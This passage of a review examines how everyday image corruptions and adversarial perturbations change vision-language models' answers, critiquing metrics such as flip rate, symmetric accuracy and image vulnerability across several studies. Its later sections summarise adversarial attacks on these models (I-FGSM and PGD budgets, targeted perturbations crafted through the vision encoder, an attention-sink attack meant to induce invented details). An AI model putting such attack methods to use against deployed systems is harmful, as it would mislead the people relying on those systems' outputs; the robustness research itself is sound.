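The counts of "new" hallucinations almost certainly include every wrong answer on an altered image, even if the answer was already wrong on the clean image. Under the everyday changes, the counts stay within about 8% of the clean total on MMVP, 2% on VHTest and 5% on POPE. That would be a strange coincidence if they covered only answers that the changes had turned from right to wrong. JPEG compression would have had to turn 253 of the 346 correct answers on MMVP wrong, while symmetric accuracy rose slightly, from 0.356 to 0.373.

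Such a count can still give the minimum number of right answers that turned wrong. I-FGSM images produced 416 failures, 162 more than clean images, so at least 162 of the 346 answers that were right on clean images, or 47%, must have turned wrong. For noise the minimum is 21, but the count would be the same if 121 right answers had turned wrong and 100 wrong ones had turned right.

Without the total number of failures on clean images, the count can even make a perturbation seem to increase failures when it reduces them. Blur gives 5,410 "new successful" cases for Qwen-VL-Chat on POPE, but the model had about 7,617 failures on the clean photographs, so blur reduced failures by about 2,200 overall.

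Together, symmetric accuracy and the count of wrong answers show how many pairs the model got wrong on both questions and how many on only one. If N pairs contain W wrong answers and a share s of the pairs is entirely right, then (1 − s)N pairs contain at least one error, and W − (1 − s)N pairs must be wrong on both questions. The other pairs with an error have exactly one right answer, which means that the model gave the same answer to a question and its negation.

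| LLaVA-1.5 | Both right | Same answer to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, clean | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| MMVP, I-FGSM | 5% | 51% | 44% |
| POPE, clean | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| POPE, PGD | 3% | 80% | 17% |

Symmetric accuracy is close to zero in both adversarial rows, but for different reasons. On POPE, the model mostly gave the same answer to a question and its negation, as it would if it always answered "yes" or always answered "no". On MMVP, it got both wrong in nearly half the pairs, which may partly be because VHExpansion can make separate images for a question and its negation.

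The POPE row uses PGD because the I-FGSM figures are inconsistent. A symmetric accuracy of 0.017 implies that at least 8,847 of the 9,000 pairs contain an error, but the paper reports only 7,588 errors. GPT-4o's counts of around 900 on altered POPE images also need care because they come from a sample of 3,000 cases.

### Answer flips

Later studies mostly compare each answer on an altered image with the same model's answer on the original. An answer flip is any difference between the two, whether or not the first answer was right. Rosenfeld and colleagues and Wani and colleagues both report two measures based on flips:

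- the flip rate, which is the share of altered images on which the answer differs from the answer to the original;
- image vulnerability, which is the share of original images with at least one flip among their altered versions.

Flip rate and vulnerability can differ widely. Wani and colleagues made about 24 versions of each image and found a flip rate of 7.9% and a vulnerability of 37.6%. For shrinking, they made only one version of each image, so the two figures were necessarily equal, at 7.9%.

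Vulnerability can only rise or stay the same when a tester adds another version, because one flip is enough to count an image as vulnerable. With m versions and a flip rate of r, it lies between r, if the same images flip every time, and mr (or 100%, if that is lower), if every flip affects a different image. Eight sideways shifts with a flip rate of 6.2% could therefore affect between 6.2% and 49.6% of images. If flips occurred at random, the figure would be 1 − (1 − 0.062)⁸, or 40%. Wani and colleagues found 16.8%, so the flips must cluster on certain images. Vulnerability helps find those images, but comparing it between studies makes sense only if they tried the same versions.

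Flip rates don't depend on the stored answers, so mistakes in POPE's labels don't affect them. For the same reason, a flip rate doesn't show whether the model is hallucinating more. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a study of models that locate items on a computer screen, changed the visual style of the screens and found that 698 of 4,680 predictions (14.9%) flipped. Of these, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

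In a yes/no test, every flip changes whether the answer is right. If a study reports both the flip rate f and the accuracy drop d, readers can therefore work out that (f + d)/2 of the answers went from right to wrong and (f − d)/2 went from wrong to right. A study that reports only the flip rate would give a perfect score to a model that says "yes" to every question, since its answers never change.

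Definitions of "flip rate" also vary. Saxena and colleagues count only answers that go from right to wrong. Under either definition, the flip rate misses changes in probability that leave the answer the same, such as a "yes" that falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Compared to What?*, a study of language models. They found that measures based on these probabilities detect real effects far more reliably, but testers can use such measures only if they have access to the probabilities.

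### Accuracy drop relative to what the image contributes

A drop of seven points means one thing if a model depends heavily on the picture and another if it could answer most of the questions without one. Saxena and colleagues therefore run each test once with no image at all. They call the difference visual gain, and divide the accuracy drop by it:

visual gain = accuracy on clean images − accuracy with no image

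relative corruption error = (accuracy drop / visual gain) × 100%

At 100%, the model does no better with the altered image than with no image. Above 100%, it would do better without the image. A negative value means that accuracy rose when the image was altered.

Relative error divides the drop in score by the visual gain, so the same drop can give very different relative errors. On MMBench, a test of perception, Qwen3-VL-4B scores 88.4% with images and 40.2% without, a visual gain of 48.2 points. On MMMU-Pro, which tests academic subjects, its gain is only 7.1 points. The model's worst drop on MMMU-Pro was 7.4 points, a relative error of 104%. The same drop on MMBench would be a relative error of 15%.

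Dividing by a small visual gain also magnifies noise. Averaged over all 133 changes, Qwen3-VL-4B's relative error on MMMU-Pro was −6.8%, which Saxena and colleagues call striking evidence that it barely relies on the images. But its visual gain was 7.1 points, so −6.8% is an improvement of about half a point. With a sample of a few hundred questions, the visual gain itself is uncertain by a few points. The low gain is decent evidence that the model relies weakly on images, and the negative sign of the relative error adds little to that evidence.

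The measure should work better for POPE. If a model answers "no" to every question when given no image, its no-image accuracy is 50%. If it scores 90% with images, its visual gain is 40 points, and an alteration that lowers its score by 10 points removes a quarter of that gain.

### Running the unaltered image again

Models sometimes give different answers to the same question about the same image, but all these measures attribute a changed answer to the altered image. If a model says "yes" to a question with probability a, then two runs on the same image disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), which is 18% for a = 0.9 and 48% for a = 0.6. Running the unaltered image again and counting flips in the same way controls for this.

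Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this randomness but doesn't always remove it. Kim and colleagues sent four models the same prompts twice at temperature 0, and compared the results with those of a second experiment in which they changed the labelled example portraits in the prompt.

| Model | Answers changed, same prompt | Answers changed, new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
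| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 14.4% |

In the last column alone, GPT-5.5 looks much more sensitive to the examples than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it looks less so after allowing for the repeat runs. The repeats came 15 days later, so they may also reflect changes the companies made to their systems in the meantime. Testers can avoid this by running the control alongside the altered images.

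Models that reason before answering can give more varied answers, because they may reason differently each time. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly on 43 video clips in eight set-ups. Depending on the set-up, 16.3% to 37.2% of the clips got different labels on different runs. The sample was small and the cases were hard, so these rates wouldn't carry over to simpler questions, such as whether there is a dog in a photograph.

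Random changes in a model's answers distort image vulnerability the most. If a model changed 2% of its answers at random on each run, 24 repeats of the unaltered image would produce at least one flip for 38% of images. That is almost exactly the vulnerability that Wani and colleagues found with their 24 altered versions. Their result must have another cause, since they used the probability of each answer instead of sampling one, which leaves little room for chance. Their "four independent runs" used different images each time, so they don't serve as a control. Rosenfeld and colleagues switched sampling off, which should also leave little room for chance in models run on their own computers, but is less certain to do so for GPT-4o and Gemini, which run on the companies' servers.

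Liu and colleagues repeated one test, on LLaVA-1.5 with I-FGSM images, and got symmetric accuracies between 0.040 and 0.051 depending on how many runs they averaged. They concluded that a single run is reliable. But individual answers can change between runs while the average stays steady, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Kim and colleagues found two models whose overall scores hardly changed between runs with different examples, although about 30% of their individual answers changed at least once. The repeats also need to be on clean images, and there should be as many repeats as altered versions, so that vulnerability has the same number of chances to rise in both.

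Repeat runs show whether altering the image matters at all. A claim about one kind of change also needs a comparison with another kind, as Yang and colleagues found with text. A language model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, which would suggest bias on its own, but it also changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Similarly, a tester who thinks that blur in particular misleads a model should first compare it with a trivial edit, such as a shift of a few pixels.

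## How often do everyday changes alter what models report, and in which direction?

VHExpansion produced the first broad set of results in 2024. Liu and colleagues applied its four common perturbations to the images in MMVP, VHTest and POPE and tested seven models on them: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL-Chat, Cambrian-1 and GPT-4o. Symmetric accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly both as written and when negated, fell in 64 of the 84 combinations of model, test set and perturbation and rose in the other 20. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

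Each perturbation accounts for 21 combinations, and the averages below weight them equally.

| Change | Average effect on symmetric accuracy | Rises (of 21) | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −0.018 | 5 | InstructBLIP on MMVP, 0.320 to 0.187 | Qwen-VL-Chat on POPE, 0.354 to 0.413 |
| Brightness | −0.036 | 2 | InstructBLIP on MMVP, 0.320 to 0.177 | Qwen-VL-Chat on VHTest, 0.156 to 0.164 |
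| Defocus blur | −0.051 | 1 | LLaVA-OneVision on POPE, 0.843 to 0.646 | Qwen-VL-Chat on POPE, 0.354 to 0.486 |
| JPEG compression | −0.002 | 12 | LLaVA-OneVision on POPE, 0.843 to 0.724 | InstructBLIP on VHTest, 0.117 to 0.177 |

On average, the scores support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that most models are generally robust to these changes, but nine of the 84 scores fell by more than 0.1. Blur caused six of those falls. JPEG compression raised the score more often than it lowered it. Many of the small differences in score are probably noise, especially on MMVP, where 0.01 is only three pairs of questions out of 300.

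GPT-4o had the best scores on clean images in MMVP and VHTest, and blur hurt it more than most of the other models tested. Its score fell from 0.663 to 0.543 on MMVP and from 0.423 to 0.271 on VHTest, where its drop was the largest of any model. A model that reads more fine details correctly in clean images has more correct answers to lose when blur removes those details.

### Three exceptions, pair by pair

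As with LLaVA-1.5 earlier, the published counts of wrong answers help to show what lies behind three of the largest exceptions:

| | Both right | Same answer to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, POPE, clean | 84% | 9% | 6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, POPE, blur | 65% | 31% | 5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, POPE, clean | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, POPE, blur | 49% | 43% | 9% |
| InstructBLIP, VHTest, clean | 12% | 73% | 15% |
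| InstructBLIP, VHTest, JPEG | 18% | 63% | 19% |

LLaVA-OneVision's drop under blur came entirely from pairs in which it gave the same answer to a question and its negation. Blur seems to have pushed the model towards repeating one answer, though it is unclear from the figures whether that answer was "yes" or "no". If blur had simply hidden objects from a model that handles negation well, the model would have answered "no" to "Is there a dog?" and "yes" to "Is there no dog?", but pairs with both answers wrong became slightly rarer.

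InstructBLIP's improvement under compression is mostly an effect of the scoring. Its wrong answers on VHTest fell only from about 1,244 to 1,216 out of 2,400. The model less often gave the same answer to both questions in a pair, so it got more pairs entirely right and more entirely wrong.

Qwen-VL-Chat's improvement looks more genuine. Blur more than halved the number of pairs in which the model got both questions wrong, while the share of pairs with identical answers hardly changed. The paper doesn't explain why blurring a photograph would help.

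### Shifts of a few pixels

Later studies used gentler alterations and counted how often models' answers changed. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested five open models with their 27 versions of each image on NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 test cases that pair each question with two photographs requiring different answers. Depending on the model, 4% to 9% of the altered versions changed the answer. The share of images with at least one such version ranged from 23% for LLaVA-1.5 to 52% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

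They also ran two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the first 560 images. At least one of the eight sideways shifts changed GPT-4o's answer on 19% of the images and Gemini's on 17%. A single shift changed the answer much less often, as the first row below shows.

| Altered versions that changed the answer | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Phi-3.5-Vision (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift of 4 to 16 pixels | 8% | 7% | 5% |
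| Margin added or cropped | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Shrunk to 0.9 | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| Shrunk and padded | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Rotated by 30° | 8% | 8% | 16% |

The share of GPT-4o's answers that changed is suspiciously even across alterations. Rotating a photograph by 30° changes it far more than shifting it four pixels, and Phi-3.5-Vision's answers changed more often under rotation, but GPT-4o's changed equally often in both cases. Ordinary variation between runs would also change a constant share of answers, whatever the tester did to the image. A closed model may answer the same input differently each time even with sampling off, and Rosenfeld and colleagues report no repeat runs on unaltered images. The evidence that tiny shifts matter is stronger for the open models.

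When Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted the picture of two monarch butterflies sideways by various amounts, the probability of the answer from one of those, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changed in large steps instead of staying near 50%. Its answers therefore flip not only when the model is almost undecided.

Geometric changes can alter the correct answer, for instance when a rotation affects what counts as "above". To rule this out, Wani and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-2B on 100 images from another question set, using changes that leave every object in place. Gaussian blur changed 8.0% of the answers, JPEG compression at quality 70 changed 7.4%, motion blur 4.3% and noise 2.9%. Brightness and contrast shifts changed at most 1.8%. With only 100 images the ranking is rough, but the rates for Gaussian blur and compression are close to the 6% to 8% that they found for shifts, margins and scaling on the much larger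 SEED-Bench. Rotation changed more answers on SEED-Bench, at 12.2%.

Larger models did not do better. In each of the three families that Wani and colleagues tested, a bigger model had more images with at least one flip:

| Smaller and larger model | Accuracy on SEED-Bench | Images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B and 4B | 61.7% and 65.4% | 37.6% and 47.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5B and 7B | 33.0% and 55.9% | 19.9% and 25.5% |
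| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 47.0% and 53.0% | 47.1% and 67.1% |

LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B is the most stable model here and also the least accurate. The questions are multiple-choice, and guessing among four options would get about 25%. The model scores not far above that, so part of its stability may come from using the images less. The difference between Gemma 3 4B and 12B is harder to explain this way, since both score well above chance.

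### Damage that looks bad and damage that is bad

In VLM-RobustBench, how bad an image change looked often didn't match how much it affected models. Saxena and colleagues tested nine open models from 2025 and early 2026 on 869 MMBench questions and 532 MMMU-Pro questions, under all 133 settings.

Most mild changes had little effect on MMBench scores. Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the 42 low-severity changes lowered scores by one percentage point or less. The average loss over all 133 settings was between 1.7 and 3.5 points. A few settings lowered scores far more, and each model's largest loss was between 26.3 and 33.9 points.

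Saxena and colleagues compare severe darkening, which lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, with the mildest glass blur, which lowered it by 8.1. The darkened photograph looks much worse to a person. Mild solarising, which inverts only the brightest values, lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. The table gives the average losses for glass blur and some of the on/off changes. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

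| Change | Points lost on MMBench | Points lost on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic contrast | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Glass blur, low | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |

A vertical flip swaps top and bottom, and colour inversion turns a red car cyan, but the stored MMBench answers stay the same. A model that describes the altered picture correctly therefore loses points on any question about position or colour. Saxena and colleagues overstate the case when they call these changes trivial and their effects catastrophic. Without a human check, nobody knows how much of the 10-point drop is model error.

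Glass blur doesn't have this problem, since it moves pixels only slightly. But on both question sets, it did the most harm at the low level, less at the middle level and the least at the high level. More of the same damage is unlikely to help. The effect has several settings, such as how far pixels move and how often the program repeats the shuffle, so the three levels may not increase the disturbance as their names suggest.

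The largest losses came from enlarging the image. Upsampling by a factor of six, the high setting, removed 65.6% of what the images contributed to accuracy on MMBench, or roughly 30 points. Strong elastic distortion removed 53.8%, but it bends the objects in a picture, whereas enlarging a picture removes almost nothing from it. Saxena and colleagues suspect that interpolation artefacts caused the loss from upsampling. The cause could also be that the models or their software handle very large images badly, for example by shrinking them again or hitting a limit on input size. In that case, the result is a useful warning about image handling but weak evidence of how well models cope with poor pictures.

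The families also differ in how sensitive they are to each perturbation. Under severe shot noise, Gemma 3 lost 12.9 points and the Qwen3-VL models lost 5.1, while under severe pixelation the InternVL3.5 models lost 13.0 and the Qwen3-VL models lost 6.1. A single perturbation or severity is therefore a poor basis for ranking models. For example, a test that used only noise might rank Gemma lower than a test with a broader selection would.

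### GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8

Jung and colleagues report some of the few figures available for closed models released in 2026. They applied the modest exposure shifts described earlier, brightening or darkening images from M3CoT, a set of questions that require multi-step reasoning.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original images | 93.2% | 91.8% | 68.3% | 47.8% |
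| Answer flips | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.6% | 62.4% |

The percentages in the second row must be the share of images whose answer flipped at least once across 15 altered versions, not the chance that a single alteration changes the answer. According to the paper's appendix, each model saw 15 altered versions of every image, and GPT-5.5 had 41 flips, which at a rate of 9.6% implies about 427 images. The chance that a single exposure shift changes the answer is between 0.6% and 9.6% for GPT-5.5, and between 1.4% and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

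Random variation between runs could also cause a flip on any of the 15 attempts. If a model randomly changed a share r of its answers on each attempt, spread evenly over the images, the expected share of images with at least one flip would be 1 − (1 − r)¹⁵. An r of 0.7% gives GPT-5.5's result, and an r of 1.6% gives Claude's. If the random changes fell mostly on a few difficult questions, r would have to be higher. Neither value is unusual. In Kim and colleagues' portrait experiment, GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers when it received identical prompts twice, although those questions may have been harder.

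Jung and colleagues checked repeatability by running one complete setting twice on an open model, and all 1,040 outputs matched. Chance therefore doesn't explain the flips of Qwen3-VL-8B, and it probably doesn't explain those of Gemma 3 12B, which ran under the same fixed conditions. They report no such check for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so the figures of 9.6% and 21.7% are best read as upper limits on the share of images for which the exposure shifts themselves changed the answer.

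Qwen3-VL-8B flipped on 47.6% of all questions, but 31 of GPT-5.5's 41 flips (76%) were on questions where Qwen3-VL-8B also flipped. This overlap is not clear evidence that the images caused the flips, because difficult questions would produce it too. When a model is almost evenly split between answers, both an exposure shift and chance are more likely to change its response.

How often answers changed depended more on the kind of question than on the kind of image change. In the collections that Jung and colleagues built with their open models, exposure shifts changed at least one of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers for 42.7% of the science questions but only 19.1% of those about robot scenes. For the science questions, the rates were similar for white balance (44.3%) and double compression (43.6%).

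### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

A flip can also correct an error. Wani and colleagues counted both directions for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEED-Bench:

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 694 | 618 |
| Margin or crop | 725 | 642 |
| Shrinking | 95 | 106 |
| Shrinking and padding | 232 | 181 |
| Rotation | 390 | 262 |

Across the 73,353 altered images in these rows, 2,136 answers went from right to wrong and 1,809 from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by less than half a percentage point, even though more than 5% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Rotation was the only alteration that clearly produced more new errors than corrections.

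The model started with more right answers than wrong ones, so it had more right answers to lose. As a share of each group, 4.7% of the right answers became wrong and 6.4% of the wrong ones became right, so wrong answers were somewhat more likely to change. This fits a result from Rosenfeld and colleagues, who found that a model is much more likely to be correct when its answer stays the same across all the changes to the image. They could also use the stability of small open models' answers to predict which questions a large closed model would get right.

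Corrections are also common in Jung and colleagues' data. On images that caused a flip, the two open models were right about 30% of the time. Those flips were corrections, because an answer that changed and is now right must have been wrong before. Jung and colleagues correctly cite the same figure as evidence that most flips are errors.

Some experiments can't show whether altering an image turns wrong answers into right ones, because they start only with correct answers. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images that two small models had both answered correctly. Each model's accuracy fell from 100% to 97%. Three errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

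In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models and found that mild damage can instead raise accuracy while making the models' probabilities less trustworthy. To build their test set, Bench-C, they started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks and altered each image in 19 ways at five severities. They ran three small models on these and kept the 1,750 questions on which all three models' answers varied with severity. From these they took the 849 that scored highest on a combination of variability and difference from the questions already chosen, giving 80,655 altered cases.

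To measure trustworthiness, Sui and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options before and after the damage. Their Robustness Alignment Score combines two quantities. One is normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when it is spread evenly. The other is the gap between confidence and correctness:

C is |1 − confidence in the chosen answer| if the answer is right, and that confidence if the answer is wrong.

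Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.80 on the clean image and 0.50 on a noisy one, with every other option lower. Its answer is right both times, so accuracy doesn't change, but C, which is meant to detect this kind of weakening, rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

The same formula gives a less convincing result when the model is unsure. Suppose the model gives a wrong option 0.45 and the right one 0.35 on the clean image, and after mild blur the right one leads with 0.40. The model has corrected its mistake, but C rises from 0.45 to 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, which counts as worse. C rises whenever a wrong answer turns right and the model's confidence in its chosen answer is below 50% both before and after the change. The measure therefore partly builds in the combination of higher accuracy and worse alignment, at least for questions on which models are unsure.

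Sui and colleagues selected Bench-C's questions for sensitivity to image damage. Most of the 13 models tested were not among the three used to select the questions, but models tend to be unstable on the same questions, as the overlap between GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B shows. Answers should therefore flip in both directions much more often in Bench-C than on ordinary questions, so the size of any rise in accuracy there can't be generalized to other sets. It is still credible that mild damage sometimes helps, because JPEG compression helped in 12 of VHExpansion's 21 combinations, and those questions were not selected for sensitivity to damage.

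### More false reports, or fewer?

These results don't yet show whether altered images make models report more things that aren't there, because changed answers to multiple-choice questions about diagrams or robot arms can reflect any kind of error. POPE is better suited to this question, since it separates cases where the model wrongly says "yes" to an absent object from cases where it wrongly says "no" to a present one.

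Wani and colleagues ran two sizes of Qwen3-VL, 2B and 8B, on the 3,000 questions of POPE's adversarial version, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. Rotating and scaling the images mostly made the models miss objects they had reported correctly before, though it also made them withdraw some false reports. Wani and colleagues describe this as a drift towards "no", the model's usual answer to a blank image.

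This kind of drift improves one measure and worsens another. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them about objects that are in the image, and it misses 50 objects and invents 50, for an accuracy of 90%. If rotation raises the misses to 100 and lowers the inventions to 30, the model invents 40% fewer objects but makes 130 errors instead of 100. Hallucination has increased if the term covers missed objects, as it does in VHTest and in VHExpansion's scoring, but has decreased if it covers only invented ones.

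The evidence for a general drift towards "no" is weaker than the paper's main text suggests. Wani and colleagues support the claim with cases in which the model falsely reported an object in the original photograph. They give an average "flip margin" of −0.96 for these cases, which means that "no" had become about 2.6 times as likely as "yes". But a false "yes" can only flip to "no", so if the average covers only the answers that flipped, as its name suggests, it had to be negative. Showing a drift requires comparing these flips with the correct "no" answers that turned into false reports.

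The paper's appendix includes that comparison, and the result depends on the change. Cropping and text overlays more often turned a correct "no" into a false "yes". The overlay text may be responsible for some of this. On SEED-Bench, Wani and colleagues wrote an answer on each image that the model had not chosen. If they did the same on POPE, every image that had received a correct "no" then had "yes" written on it. That explanation doesn't apply to cropping, which removes a strip of the picture and adds nothing, so a new report of an absent object is hard to justify.

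Results for free descriptions differ from those for rotation and scaling. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) applied increasingly strong perturbations to a small, fixed subset of AMBER's images and tested LLaVA-1.6, an open model from 2024. The model's hallucination rate rose with the strength of the perturbation, though the paper only plots this rise and doesn't state its size in the text. On AMBER's unaltered images, 8.3% of the objects in the model's descriptions were not in the image.

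The perturbations Sarker and colleagues name are added noise, masking, and the removal of parts of the image. Masking and removal take away evidence entirely. If a mask covers a sofa and the model still mentions one, the image it received doesn't support that report, but the sofa would be scored as correct under AMBER's labels, which describe the original photograph. Scoring by those labels would therefore miss some unsupported reports, so the true rise in hallucination may be steeper.

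The two studies' results may differ because the tasks took different forms. In a yes/no test, a model with weak evidence can fall back on "no", which answers the question without naming any object. A model asked to describe a picture has no equivalent answer, and it usually writes a description of normal length even when the picture is unclear. If it can't make out what is on a table, it may fill the gap with things usually found on tables. It could instead write that part of the picture is unclear, but it would have to recognise that the picture is damaged, and the models in *DistortBench* tended to underestimate damage.

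The models also differ. Without visual evidence, Qwen3-VL answers "no", but LLaVA-1.5, a predecessor of the model that Sarker and colleagues tested, leans towards "yes". If damage to an image pushes each model towards its default answer, the same blur could lower false reports in one and raise them in the other, even on the same form of task. The alterations differ too, since a rotated photograph, unlike a masked one, still contains everything that was in it. AMBER could help to separate these explanations because it has both yes/no questions and free descriptions for the same images. A tester would only need to run one model on the same altered copies in both forms.

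### Text in photographs and documents

Misreading text is a serious kind of visual hallucination because a misread invoice amount looks as plausible as the right one. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on datasets including DocVQA, with questions about scanned documents, and TextVQA, with questions about writing in photographs, such as shop signs.

| Altered versions that changed the answer | DocVQA | TextVQA | SEED-Bench |
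|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 0.9 | 10% | 16% | 11% |
| Sideways shift | 7% | 12% | 8% |
| Rotated by 30° | 13% | 11% | 7% |

Rotation changed answers about documents almost twice as often as answers to SEED-Bench's general questions. Across all 27 versions, 37% of the DocVQA images and 38% of the TextVQA images had at least one changed answer, compared with 34% of the SEED-Bench images, so answers about text were only slightly less stable overall.

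The document pages were probably hard to read before any alteration. Rosenfeld and colleagues first shrank large images to at most 1,024 pixels. If that limit applies to the longer side, the small letters of 10-point print on an A4 page are about six pixels high, and shrinking the page to 0.9 of that size removes another half pixel. They report that the limit didn't reduce overall accuracy, but it leaves little room for further loss of detail.

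The answers to these questions are words and numbers rather than choices from a fixed list. Rosenfeld and colleagues ignored differences in capital letters, spaces and final full stops, but "1,500" and "1500" could still count as different answers. A flip may therefore be a harmless change of format, a wrong digit, or an amount that appears nowhere on the page. Only the last two are hallucinations, but the flip rate counts all three alike. The image changes are also milder than the fading, creases and repeated photocopying that real paperwork undergoes, which can make a figure illegible and leave "I cannot read this" as the only correct answer.

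## How often do adversarial perturbations make models report what is not there?

In VHExpansion's experiments, adversarial patterns lowered accuracy much more than everyday changes did, even though they altered the pixels less. Liu and colleagues ran two attacks, I-FGSM and PGD, on five open models from 2023 and 2024 with a budget of 8/255. Symmetric accuracy fell in all 30 combinations of model, test set and attack, by an average of 0.21 for I-FGSM and 0.17 for PGD. On the same models and test sets, blur and brightening each lowered it by about 0.035. Gaussian noise changed the pixels much more than the attacks did but lowered it by only 0.02, so the drop depended far more on a pattern's design than on its size.

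| Symmetric accuracy, clean → I-FGSM | MMVP | VHTest | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.356 → 0.051 | 0.308 → 0.102 | 0.468 → 0.017 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.320 → 0.080 | 0.117 → 0.053 | 0.444 → 0.152 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.210 → 0.027 | 0.156 → 0.097 | 0.354 → 0.072 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.430 → 0.263 | 0.287 → 0.144 | 0.798 → 0.526 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.333 → 0.297 | 0.328 → 0.147 | 0.843 → 0.573 |

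LLaVA-1.5's score on POPE fell the most. The published error count doesn't fit the reduced score, but PGD lowered the same model's score to 0.030, so a fall to almost zero is still credible.

I-FGSM barely changed LLaVA-OneVision's symmetric accuracy on MMVP, and brightening the images lowered it more, to 0.273. But under I-FGSM the model's wrong answers rose from about 237 to 300 out of 600, which is chance level, and the share of pairs with both answers wrong rose from 12% to 30%. Symmetric accuracy misses most of this increase because it credits a pair only when both answers are right, so a second error in the same pair doesn't lower the score.

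I-FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and test set, though Liu and colleagues write that it does so consistently. Both exceptions were on MMVP, where the two attacks tied for InstructBLIP (0.080) and PGD lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy further (to 0.283, against 0.297 for I-FGSM). PGD also produced more wrong answers than I-FGSM in three combinations, but the I-FGSM count is suspect for one of them, LLaVA-1.5 on POPE.

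A small perturbation budget is enough to cause most of the damage. With I-FGSM on MMVP, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.080 at 4/255, 0.051 at 8/255, 0.047 at 12/255 and 0.053 at 16/255. The last three scores differ by about two pairs of questions out of 300, less than the variation between repeated runs. Halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 keeps about nine tenths of the effect. Cutting the search from 500 iterations to 100 also keeps most of it, with a score of 0.090 compared with 0.051.

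### Wrong answers, invented details and chosen descriptions

These results don't show how often the models reported something absent, because Liu and colleagues do not separate a false "yes" from a false "no". Suppose a tester adds an adversarial pattern to a photograph of a dog on some steps. The model might then do any of the following:

- deny that there is a dog, or describe the picture vaguely as a blurred texture;
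- describe the dog correctly but add a ball that nobody chose and that isn't there;
- describe a cat, because the tester computed the pattern to imitate a picture of a cat.

An "untargeted" perturbation is meant only to move the model away from the right answer, while a "targeted" one is meant to produce a particular false answer. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) compared the two on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the targeted test, they paired each photograph at random with another and tried to make the model describe that one instead. They searched for both kinds of perturbation using only the vision encoder.

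| Success rate | Untargeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

A budget of 0.05 is about 13/255. Changing a model's description was easy, but getting it to give a chosen description was much harder. An untargeted attack counted as a success if another language model classified the new description as different in content from the old one. A vague caption therefore counts as much as an invented object, so a success rate above 93% is weak evidence of hallucination in the narrow sense.

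Phi-3.5-Vision's rate of about 2% is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Any pattern that fits a budget of 0.05 also fits 0.20, so a better search would do at least as well with the larger budget. The flat rate suggests that the search stopped making progress before it used the larger budget. Zini and colleagues ran only 50 iterations. Although they call the method I-FGSM, their pseudocode also follows the raw gradient, which can make the steps very small.

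### Making a description drift away from the image

*Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2025) presents an attack that exploits attention and is meant to make models invent details, without choosing which ones. For each token it writes, a language model divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens. Sometimes one token, called an attention sink, receives a very large share from almost every token after it. The team found that sinks in image descriptions tend to be uninformative. In LLaVA-1.5's answers, up to 73.5% of them were tokens such as punctuation marks and articles. The text after a sink also matched the image less well than the text before it, as measured by CLIP.

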